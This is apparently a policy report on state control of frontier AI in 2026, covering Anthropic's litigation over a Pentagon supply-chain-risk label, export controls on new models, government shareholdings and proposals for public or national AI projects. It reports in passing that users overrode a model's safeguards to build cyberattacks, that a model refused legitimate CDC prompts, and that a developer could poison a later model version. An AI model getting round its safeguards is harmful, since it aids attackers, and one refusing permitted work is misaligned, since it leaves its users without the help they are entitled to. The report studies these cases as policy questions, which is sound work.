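| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

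The difference is partly due to the wording. Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a military computer. Anthropic had stated its conditions openly, and in Lin's view, negotiating hard did not make it an adversary.

The D.C. Circuit's majority read "manipulate" in section 4713 to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under this definition, the law depends on what a supplier does, regardless of motive, according to the passages of the ruling quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A company that openly limits how its model works could then pose a supply-chain risk even if it meant no harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over this definition.

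The wording cannot explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation, because the First Amendment stops the government from punishing people for criticising it, whichever procurement law it uses. In April the D.C. Circuit had attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lin attributed it to Anthropic's public criticism. The refusal and the criticism happened together, so timing alone can't show which one led to the designation.

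Lin had some strong evidence about motive. In his four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, yet the next morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. It is hard to believe that Michael thought the company might sabotage American weapons. The government's best reply is that Anthropic's restrictions became a problem only when the Pentagon wanted wider uses, and that it would have excluded a company with the same terms that had kept quiet. The government might well have bought from someone else, but this does not explain the ban on doing any business with Anthropic.

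The judges also disagreed about the technology. The government first argued that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, and the government then argued that the company might poison a later version. Lin answered that any AI supplier could do this, and that the Pentagon tests new versions before using them.

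At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao worried more about the unpredictability of AI itself. Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that overly constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

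His concern is reasonable even if Anthropic has no remote switch, because training can make a model refuse a task. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with its partners to fix this. Testing reduces the risk but can't cover every situation in a war. But all the leading models are unpredictable to some degree, so his concern is a better reason for buying carefully than for singling out one company.

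The two courts also differed in how far they would defer to the Pentagon. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit in April weighed possible financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. Judge Lin accepted that national security officials deserve deference, but required them to give some concrete reason to expect sabotage.

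Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority also disagreed about the missing procedures. Lin found that the Pentagon had not discussed any milder measures, and that the required risk assessment came from Michael instead of the intelligence official named in the rules. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March. The majority thought an earlier chance to respond would not have changed Hegseth's decision. This may be true, but by that reasoning the chance to respond protects a company least when the official has already made up his mind.

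Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had no authority to tell agencies to stop using its products. A president who had just called a supplier woke would be in a much weaker position to drop it than one who did so because its model performed badly.

### What followed the rulings

The DC Circuit left the section 4713 designation in place in April, and it remains in force. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* (2026) explains that military contractors can do other business with Anthropic but can't use its products in work on the covered Pentagon systems.

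On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, with all its judges if necessary. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

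Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear Anthropic's case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, especially without a count of the rehearing requests the court turned down.

If the majority's reading of the law stands, other developers will have a strong reason to accept whatever lawful uses the Pentagon wants. A company that refused would lose its Pentagon contract and might lose other customers too. Such compliance would centralise decisions about military use without reducing the number of developers.

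### Control over the release of new models

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days so that officials can look for dangerous cyber capabilities and other threats to national security. The order states that it creates no compulsory licence or permit. By late June the government had not published the detailed procedures or the tests for identifying which models it wanted to review.

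The events of that month are easy to confuse because Anthropic gave several models similar names. The April model was Mythos Preview, not Mythos 5 as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) states. On 9 June, Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a safety report on the two later models. Fable 5 was essentially Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
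|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, which gives selected users Mythos Preview for cyber defence |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic publishes its safety report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts off access worldwide |
| 25 June | News outlets report that the administration has asked OpenAI to stage the release of GPT-5.6 |
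| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its controls, and Anthropic begins to restore access |

Anthropic had shown the government its new model, Fable, before releasing it and had worked with officials to reduce the risks. But within days of the release, reports emerged that users could override Fable's safeguards and use it to develop cyberattacks. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using the model within 90 minutes. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American, so it cut off access for everyone.

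Export controls mostly covered chips and other hardware before the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which HSF Kramer describes as the first use of such controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Export law lets the government control a release quickly and flexibly, because the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it has done with Nvidia, without first writing an industry-wide rule.

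Officials had reason to want a power they could use quickly. Mythos Preview had reportedly found weaknesses in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades. If attackers could get similar abilities by tricking a public model, each extra day the model stayed online might give them more weaknesses to exploit. Congress could not have passed a law in time, and the voluntary review did not let the government withdraw a model after release.

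Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The order barred a Canadian engineer who wanted to repair a hospital's network, but would have let an American criminal keep access if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. The order also affected foreign employees of American companies. HSF Kramer reports that Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government after its Canadian teams lost access.

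Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may bring faster results than litigation. The case is consistent with this, but it is unclear whether cooperation, technical repairs or customer complaints led the government to lift the controls. It is also unresolved whether the restrictions were legal, although HSF Kramer cites a Politico headline suggesting that they might not be.

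The firm also asks how voluntary the review is when an export order may follow. Anthropic took part, so its experience shows that taking part gives no protection, but not that the government punishes companies for staying out. A developer might still join to learn about official objections before it has promised a model to customers.

OpenAI had less to lose from cooperating. The administration reportedly asked it to offer GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved organisations while officials examined the security concerns. OpenAI could in theory refuse, but the request came within two weeks of the export order against its rival. Such informal pressure is hard for courts or Congress to check because there may be no written order to review.

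Both the review and the staged release delay the public's access to a new model more than the developer's. During a 30-day review, the company can normally keep using the model for its own research, and officials learn what the model can do before anyone else outside the company. These measures would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which began during a test.

Export orders may spread AI capability in the long run. A foreign company that has lost its main AI tool overnight has a reason to keep a backup, perhaps a Chinese open-weight model that it can run on its own computers. One eighteen-day shutdown may be too short to change many companies' habits, but repeated shutdowns would make American models less attractive even to allies.

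### Access for chosen users

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's own decision. The company judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to the public and gave it to a few dozen cybersecurity firms, large technology companies and the US government. Anthropic briefed senior officials first and spent its own money helping to secure critical software.

The argument for restricted access is that defenders need a head start. If a model can find a serious flaw in a popular operating system, the system's maker should have time to repair it before criminals can use the model to search for it. A short list of users also makes leaks less likely. If, for example, each organisation had an independent 1 per cent chance of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one failure would be about 33 per cent with 40 organisations (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) and 98 per cent with 400.

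Limiting access to a short list of users also favours those users. Large technology companies can secure their products first and perhaps advertise the fact, while smaller competitors and foreign hospitals wait. If the model is also good at ordinary programming, the chosen users gain an advantage unrelated to security. Anthropic or the government can reduce this problem by publishing the criteria for access, limiting what the model may be used for and setting a date for wider release.

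The government had more influence over the June cases. It decided when vetted users could return to Mythos 5, and it reportedly wanted OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to organisations on an approved list. A firm that picks its own trial customers may choose badly or in its own interest, but a customer it rejects may find another supplier. If the government approved the users of every leading model, an organisation it rejected would have no comparable model to use.

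The government did not apply its security judgements consistently. While it defended Anthropic's designation in court, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model. Lin cited this as further evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. Another explanation is that agencies wanted different things. In that case, national security was not bringing AI under a single authority, since the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic while other agencies were starting to work with it.

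### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The next measure was voluntary and much milder. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026).

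Supporters can argue that companies often agree to more in a voluntary document than Congress could pass, and that an outside auditor may find problems that executives would rather ignore. Critics can reply that a company can keep its promises while doing so is easy and drop them when a competitor gets ahead. The signatories include the richest developers, who can easily afford auditors, so the Accord could burden smaller firms more if it became a condition for government contracts. So far, it has done almost nothing to centralise AI development.

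Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, a few days after meeting the AI executives (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton's report is due around February 2027. A White House body like this can make agencies work together, which might prevent a repeat of the contradictory treatment of Anthropic. This coordination would centralise decisions within the government, even if the government gained no new power over companies.

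The president can't give the Force legal powers that Congress hasn't granted, but export controls, procurement rules and the Defense Production Act already give officials considerable power. If the Force recommends a compulsory licence for frontier models, that will probably require a new law from Congress, where Democrats will hold both houses from January. If it recommends more staged releases and company-specific export orders, the administration could try them without a new law, at least until someone challenged them in court.

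## Public money, part-ownership and publicly run AI

The US government has also begun buying shares in technology companies. Between the start of President Trump's second term and October 2026, it announced 43 deals for shares or warrants, which let the holder buy shares later at a fixed price. The deals cost about $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. On 1 December, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* put the number of companies at 41.

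Many of these companies make chips or quantum computers, or mine minerals. Trump has talked about adding OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Others want the state to own half of the AI industry, or to build its own models. The amounts and the rights vary enormously:

| Case | Amount | Instrument | Votes or vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | $8.9 billion | 9.9% of the shares, and a warrant for 5% more | Votes, mostly promised to the board |
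| US Steel, 2025 | None | A "golden share" | Veto over plant closures and some other decisions |
| OpenAI's proposal, 2026 | $42.6 billion | 5% of the company, given to a public fund | Not settled |
| Bernie Sanders's bill, 2026 | About $7 trillion | A one-time tax, paid in shares | Half the votes, and board seats |
| Genesis Mission, 2026 | Over $1 billion from companies, $100 million expected from the government | Contributions and grants | None reported |
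| DeepSeek and China's national AI fund, 2026 | Not disclosed | Shares, if the reported talks succeeded | Not disclosed |

### What the government got from Intel

In August 2025 the government agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each. Intel (2025) described the stake as passive, with no seat on the board and no governance or information rights. The government also promised to vote with the board on most matters.

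The US government paid for its Intel shares with $8.9 billion in grants that it had already awarded the company but not yet handed over. Most of the money came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that taxpayers should get shares in return for the grants.

In return for its stake in Intel, the government dropped terms that would have let it share in the company's profits or claw back earlier grants, Notebookcheck reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the government for failing to secure the worker protections in the CHIPS Act, according to the news outlet SAN.

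The government's Intel shares were worth about $41 billion in October 2026, down from a peak of $61 billion but still more than four times what it paid. Grants would not have given taxpayers this paper profit. But the profit is weak evidence that the policy helped Intel, because the shares might have risen just as much if the company had received the same money as grants.

The government's promise to vote with the board reduces other shareholders' influence. If all shareholders vote and the directors need a majority, the government's 9.9 per cent leaves them needing only 40.1 of the remaining 90.1 per cent, or about 44.5 per cent of the other shareholders' votes. Intel warned investors that the stake "reduces the voting and other governance rights of stockholders", as TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* reports.

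The warrant lets the government buy a further 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent. The October value of the government's stake implies a price of about $95 a share. At that price the warrant would be worth roughly $16 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. This gives Intel a strong reason to keep its factories, but it wouldn't prevent a sale if a buyer offered enough to make up for the loss.

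### How the government got it

In March 2026 an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued Lutnick and the company's directors, accusing the directors of breaching their duties to shareholders (The D&O Diary, *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes*, 2026). He claims the board gave away $11 billion of stock (Berg, *Intel Caved To Feds' 'Extortionary' Stock Demand, Suit Says*, 2026). That figure is higher than the official price, probably because the government bought at a discount to the market. In April the Commerce Department had the case moved to a federal court (Bloomberg Law, *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*, 2026).

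Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, quotes materials prepared for Intel's board. According to the materials, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief also heard that "rejection will have consequences" and that the board should consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration.

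These parts of the record are fairly strong evidence that the board felt it had little choice, although the full meeting notes remain under seal at Intel's request. The government had power over Intel before it owned any shares, through grants it had not yet paid and its influence over Intel's customers.

Many of the government's purchases also rest on untested legal authority, according to analysts quoted in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* welcomes the Intel lawsuit because Congress has failed to push back. A ruling against the government could make it harder to demand shares from AI developers, though it would matter less if a company offered them willingly.

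### The talks with OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in 2025. In April 2026 the company proposed a "public wealth fund" that would invest in a range of assets and share the returns with every citizen. Trump confirmed the talks in June, saying the public could become "a partner", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*.

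The Financial Times reported in July that Altman had suggested OpenAI and the other leading American developers each give 5 per cent of their shares to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends. OpenAI's stake would be worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. Ziady adds in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* that these were "early conversations" and that a deal might need an act of Congress.

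Nobody had announced an agreement by early December. Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Trump told TIME magazine around the start of October that he might take stakes in the two companies. In the same interview he firmly rejected nationalising the frontier developers, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. In late November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* still described the 5 per cent stake only as a proposal Altman had made in July.

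It's also unclear whether other developers would join. In July, a person familiar with Anthropic's position told Reuters that the company had not discussed government ownership, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. If only OpenAI gave up 5 per cent, its investors would bear a cost that its rivals' investors would not.

By then Trump was more interested in Nvidia, whose board had just reinstated its chief executive after he lobbied for it. White House officials said he was serious about a stake but had not raised it with the company. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* points out that the government has no large grants to Nvidia that it could convert into shares. The government would have to buy shares or use some other kind of pressure. Nvidia is so valuable that one per cent of it would cost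 far more than the whole Intel stake did.

### What 5 per cent would give

A 5 per cent stake entitles its owner to 5 per cent of any dividends, but OpenAI doesn't make a profit. In the first quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $5.7 billion and spent $2.22 for every dollar of revenue, losing about $7 billion. Asianet Newsable cites an estimate by the research firm PitchBook that OpenAI would need to generate around $100 billion of free cash a year by 2030 to justify its valuation. If it did, and paid it all out, the public's share would be $5 billion a year, or about $15 per American. PitchBook expected OpenAI, on its current course, to lose at least $10 billion in 2030.

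The fund would be much larger if other companies joined. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke value 5 per cent stakes in Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI at about $800 billion in total. They calculate that the government could raise $1.4 trillion by selling a tenth of the shares each year for ten years, until none were left, if prices grew by 10 per cent a year.

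Hill and Menke would prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which pays out only its returns. If the government kept the $800 billion and paid out 4 per cent of it a year, each American would get about $94 in the first year. The money would be welcome, but it would not replace the wages of someone who had lost a job to AI.

Such a fund would also have to choose between lower financial risk and a larger share in AI's success. If it kept only AI shares, it would pay out most when AI companies did best, which may be when workers needed the money most, but it would lose heavily in a crash. If it sold the shares and bought a range of assets, as OpenAI suggested, it would be safer but would gain less from an AI boom.

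Five per cent of the votes would rarely decide anything. Since a restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI's non-profit foundation has had the power to appoint the company's directors, so ordinary shareholders can't simply vote in new ones. A shareholder with 5 per cent might matter in a close vote on another matter, but if it promised to support the board, as the government did at Intel, it would only strengthen the existing managers.

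Ordinary shareholders also learn little about new models. They see a company's accounts but not its model weights or unpublished safety tests, and the government agreed to take its stake in Intel without any information rights. Officials can learn more about a new model from the voluntary 30-day review described earlier, which doesn't require them to own shares.

A 5 per cent stake carries no veto either, unless the contract adds one. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government received a golden share, which gave it a veto over decisions such as plant closures but no equity. The golden share counts as public control under the definition used here, but the Intel stake does not.

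A golden share in an AI developer could let a government veto the sale of the company, the transfer of model weights abroad or the release of a dangerous model. It would cost taxpayers nothing directly, although investors might pay less for a company whose decisions officials could block. For a government worried about security, the veto would be more useful than a passive 5 per cent stake, which would better suit a government that wanted a share of AI's profits.

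### Money for public computing

The United States also pays for researchers to use AI through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that President Biden's 2023 executive order called for. It connects researchers and teachers to compute, data and training. Inside AI Policy's *Leading Public-Interest Technologist Sees National Research Resource as a Potential Foundation* (2023) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who called the resource a start towards an "AI Public Option", meaning an AI service that the government runs alongside private ones. The pilot falls short of this because companies own and contribute much of the compute.

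The Genesis Mission, a Trump administration programme to speed up science with AI, depends on companies even more. OpenAI, Anthropic and AMD are together putting in more than $1 billion, and observers expected $100 million of new federal money. *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, says officials want chip and cloud companies to carry most of the cost while the government cuts its own research budgets.

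Its plans include a computing network for more than 14 institutions in ten south-eastern states. A platform called National Compute would also offer researchers $100 million in computing credits and connect them to chips owned by universities, laboratories and cloud companies. If an hour on an Nvidia H100 costs $2.50, the credits would pay for about 4,600 H100s for a year. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The credits could help small research groups a great deal, but would not let anyone train a frontier model.

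National Compute also plans to help government agencies test AI systems before adopting them. Each agency would keep its own criteria confidential so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. The state would learn more about the models from these tests, but AI companies would still decide whether to deploy them.

### What other governments are buying

Governments elsewhere mostly want AI that doesn't depend on American or Chinese companies. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, compare nine governments. The Economic Security Project's *Public Options* lists their four models, which are outsourcing to companies, collaborating in networks, merging state and corporate interests, and running public options. The main programmes differ in what they buy as well as in size:

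| Programme | Public money | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| China's national AI investment fund, 2025 | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | Shares in AI companies |
| India's AI mission, 2024 | 104 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years | Subsidised compute, and support for Indian models |
| EU AI gigafactories, announced in 2025 | €20 billion fund, with private money added | Four or five very large data centres |
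| UK Sovereign AI Unit, 2025 | Up to £500 million | Investment in British AI companies, and compute |

The Wire China reported that the Chinese fund was close to investing in DeepSeek's first outside funding round in mid-2026. Even a small stake might bring Beijing closer to DeepSeek, but the government already has great power over Chinese companies. If the fund did invest, that would be stronger evidence that the government wanted to back DeepSeek than that it had gained control of the company.

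In April 2025, India chose the start-up Sarvam to build a large language model that works well in Indian languages, and offered it the use of about 4,000 Nvidia H100s for six months. Support like this can help another country gain the ability to build models, but Sarvam still depends on American chips and on the officials who decide which companies get them.

The European Commission wants each gigafactory to have about 100,000 advanced chips, so five would have half a million. That would be a huge increase for European researchers and start-ups, though OpenAI had more than three times as much computing power by the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. The gap would be smaller if the gigafactories used chips newer than the H100, but OpenAI is also buying newer chips.

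Gulf states have put much of their AI investment into the leading American companies. MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi, co-led OpenAI's funding round in March 2026. A foreign state's fund therefore already owns part of OpenAI, while Americans are still debating whether their own government should. Abu Dhabi has also funded its own family of models, Falcon, and Saudi Arabia set up a state-owned AI company, Humain, in 2025.

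### The security case for publicly run AI

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman, a law professor, and Pascal, a former White House official, propose that the American government go further than buying shares. It would build and run its own data centres and models alongside the private ones, with its own technical staff, and regulate private AI companies much as it regulates utilities.

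Their utility rules include structural separation, which stops the owner of essential infrastructure from competing with its customers. American law once barred railways from owning the companies whose coal they carried, because a railway that owned a coal company could charge rival coal companies ruinous rates. A similar rule for AI might stop Google from both renting chips to Anthropic and selling a competing model. A milder rule would let Google do both but require it to offer every developer the same terms.

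Sitaraman and Pascal's most persuasive argument is that a supplier with no competitors can charge the government more, or withhold a service because its leaders disagree with government policy. They give the example of Elon Musk, who withheld his Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack. If the government could do the work itself, it would have an alternative and could bargain harder with contractors, even if it rarely used its own system.

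Competition between AI companies can give a government much of the independence that a public option would, as it did for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. The case for a public option would therefore be stronger if only one or two companies remained at the frontier.

Companies would also find it harder to restrain a government that had its own model. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance, but a public laboratory would have had to obey the officials who wanted the model. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, so they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight. Without these safeguards, a public option could remove one of the few obstacles to abuse.

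Resilience is another reason for having a second system. If a public model and a private one each failed 1 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both would be down only 0.01 per cent of the time. But if both ran on the same software, and that software failed 0.5 per cent of the time, they would be down together at least fifty times as often. A public data centre full of Nvidia chips would protect the government from a cloud company's failure but not from a flaw in the chips.

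Sitaraman and Pascal also argue that public employees should be the first to encounter any superintelligence. They think a closed, classified facility would contain it better than a company would, since companies have a commercial reason to release products early and the government has decades of experience handling nuclear weapons and disease samples.

The argument about incentives is reasonable, but secrecy makes the promised accountability harder to achieve. Congress, the courts and journalists can oversee a public laboratory only if they know what it is doing. The government also has a mixed record of keeping secrets, as the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project showed.

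Money may be the hardest problem. When Sitaraman and Pascal wrote, the Energy Department had asked for $455 million for a new AI programme, which they doubted was enough. That is less than 1 per cent of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. A public laboratory could do useful work on smaller models, such as ones that help veterans claim benefits, for a modest sum. But to build and study the most dangerous systems, it would need tens of billions of dollars a year from Congress.

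Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that many papers calling for public AI are full of misunderstandings and outdated ideas. He warns about speed in particular. If the government takes three years to approve and build a data centre, its chips may be a generation old when researchers first use them. Renting compute would be quicker, but it would bring back the dependence that the plan was meant to end.

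### The democratic case for ownership

Some advocates of public ownership care less about security than about who benefits from AI and who decides how companies use it. Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it creates shouldn't belong mainly to a few billionaires. His bill would put a one-time 50 per cent tax on the shares of the largest AI companies, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports. The government would get votes and board seats, and citizens would receive the returns as direct payments.

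One argument for full nationalisation is that if AI can do most people's jobs and outmatch most armies, the people who direct it will have powers that democracies normally give only to officials whom voters can remove. A regulator can forbid a harmful product but usually can't order a company to build a useful one, slow down its research or share its model, as an owner can. Public ownership would also end the commercial race within the country, so its laboratories would have less reason to cut safety testing.

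Sanders's plan stops short of that. With exactly half of the votes, the government could block any decision that needed a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to win a vote. Private owners would keep half of the profits and would still press for growth. In a crisis, the government and the private owners might block each other's proposals.

Full nationalisation at market prices would be extremely expensive. OpenAI alone would cost $852 billion at its March valuation. A tax paid in shares would avoid this cost, but the companies would surely argue in court that the tax seized their property without compensation.

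The deeper difficulty is that the public would control nationalised laboratories only indirectly. Voters choose a government every few years, on many issues at once, and the president's appointees would run the laboratories between elections. The pressure on Intel suggests how an administration might use that control. Supporters of nationalisation can reply that private executives don't answer to voters, and that Congress could give the laboratories an independent board. The board's independence would depend largely on whether presidents could dismiss its members.

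### The case against state ownership

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both outright nationalisation and the "soft" kind, through equity stakes and profit-sharing. He thinks markets discover good ideas by letting many companies try and fail. With the government as part-owner, officials would decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. If they chose badly, there might be no competitor free to prove them wrong.

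His argument is strongest against full nationalisation, because a single owner can close every laboratory that disagrees with it, and weaker against a passive 5 per cent stake. The Intel agreement doesn't let officials choose the company's chip designs, and nobody has shown that the government's stake has slowed Intel's research. The American chip industry of the 1960s also innovated quickly while the government was its main customer, although the government bought from several companies and did not own them.

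Ownership also gives the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates. Suppose a new safety rule would reduce OpenAI's value by 10 per cent. At the March valuation, a 5 per cent stake would lose about $4.3 billion, while a 50 per cent stake would lose $42.6 billion. Officials who were counting on the money for payments to voters might find a reason to weaken the rule. Taxes already give the government some interest in corporate profits, but shares make its gains and losses much more visible.

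If the government owned part of only one developer, it would have a reason to give that developer contracts and obstruct its rivals. Altman's plan for equal stakes in all the leading companies would reduce this favouritism, but a fund holding these stakes could still lose money if a newcomer or a free open-weight model forced prices down.

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* raises the possibility of a bailout. If OpenAI ran out of money, a government that owned part of it would have a reason to rescue it. OpenAI's finance chief suggested government support in late 2025 and then withdrew the idea. Altman said the market should deal with any failure, but it is easiest for a company to promise not to ask for a rescue while investors are still eager to fund it.

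When the US government took shares in General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG during the 2008 financial crisis, it planned to sell them once the companies had recovered, and it did. SAN notes that the newer stakes have no such exit plan. They also have no single manager, and Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations complains that Washington has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer", which leaves plenty of room for political choices.

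Thierer would rather raise money through broad taxes and deal with harms through general rules. Taxes don't require officials to choose companies or sit on boards. But a tax on profits collects little from a company that is losing billions, even though its shares may already be very valuable. A government that mainly wanted money could therefore take non-voting shares and let independent managers sell them on a fixed schedule. This would remove most of the political influence that worries Thierer, but also nearly all of the control that supporters of nationalisation want.

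### Who gains from public money

Public money can help new developers or protect existing ones, depending on who receives it and what they must do in return. A public stake in OpenAI would do little to spread AI capability to other developers, because citizens would receive some of the income through the public wealth fund but OpenAI would keep its models, chips and staff. The company might even raise money more cheaply if investors expected the government to protect it.

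The government's support for Intel could entrench the company in the United States while making the world's chip supply less concentrated. Intel is large, but it is a challenger in chip manufacturing. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from TSMC in Taiwan, so a stronger Intel would give developers another supplier.

Computing credits spread access more directly, since a university can use them without founding a company. They can also tie researchers to a donor. If a lab writes its software for one company's chips during a free year, it may have to pay that company's prices afterwards. National Compute plans to offer chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google, which should make switching easier if researchers can move their work from one type of chip to another.

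Public programmes can reduce this risk by buying from several suppliers, requiring their systems to work together and publishing the models they fund. The Pentagon similarly insisted on a second supplier for early microchips. Publishing the models would spread capability furthest, but it would also give them to foreign rivals and criminals, so governments that fund AI in the name of security are the least likely to require it.

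## One national or international project

Some proposals go much further than public shares or a public laboratory, and would put a country's frontier AI development, or the whole world's, into a single project. Nobody has run such a project for AI, so the arguments for and against it rely mainly on reasoning and historical comparisons.

### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts a government project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, rather than the army seizing the laboratories. The leading developers would more or less voluntarily join the cloud companies and the government in one venture. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

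In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Harris and Harris of the company Gladstone AI asked how the United States could run such a project and how it might fail. They interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including AI researchers, former intelligence officers and data-centre builders.

Both works begin with the problem of theft. Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. They add that the law bars American agencies from spying on American companies, but Chinese agencies do spy on them, so a breakthrough in California could reach the Chinese armed forces before it reaches the Pentagon. Some of the security specialists they interviewed thought China would most likely wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, then steal the model, sabotage the company and finish the work itself.

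Outsiders can't check much of this, because most of the witnesses are anonymous and the published text has long redactions. But some thefts are public knowledge. A former Google engineer took AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that gave them access to customers' data.

RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, according to the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

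- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professional hackers looking for easy targets
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and disloyal employees
- **SL4:** ordinary operations by the most capable states
- **SL5:** those states' highest-priority operations

In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company yet met SL3. He thought companies might need help from their governments' intelligence agencies at SL4 and SL5. A company can encrypt its weights and limit who may copy them, but it has no intelligence service to find out what a foreign agency is planning. Aschenbrenner adds that the government would have to vet and monitor researchers closely and guard the data centres. Harris and Harris also want a team that disrupts foreign intelligence operations, because the operators they interviewed didn't believe defence alone would work.

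None of this strictly requires a merger. The government could protect five companies, much as it already shares secrets with several weapons makers. A merger also wouldn't solve every security problem, since a national project would need the same data-centre components, many of which come from China.

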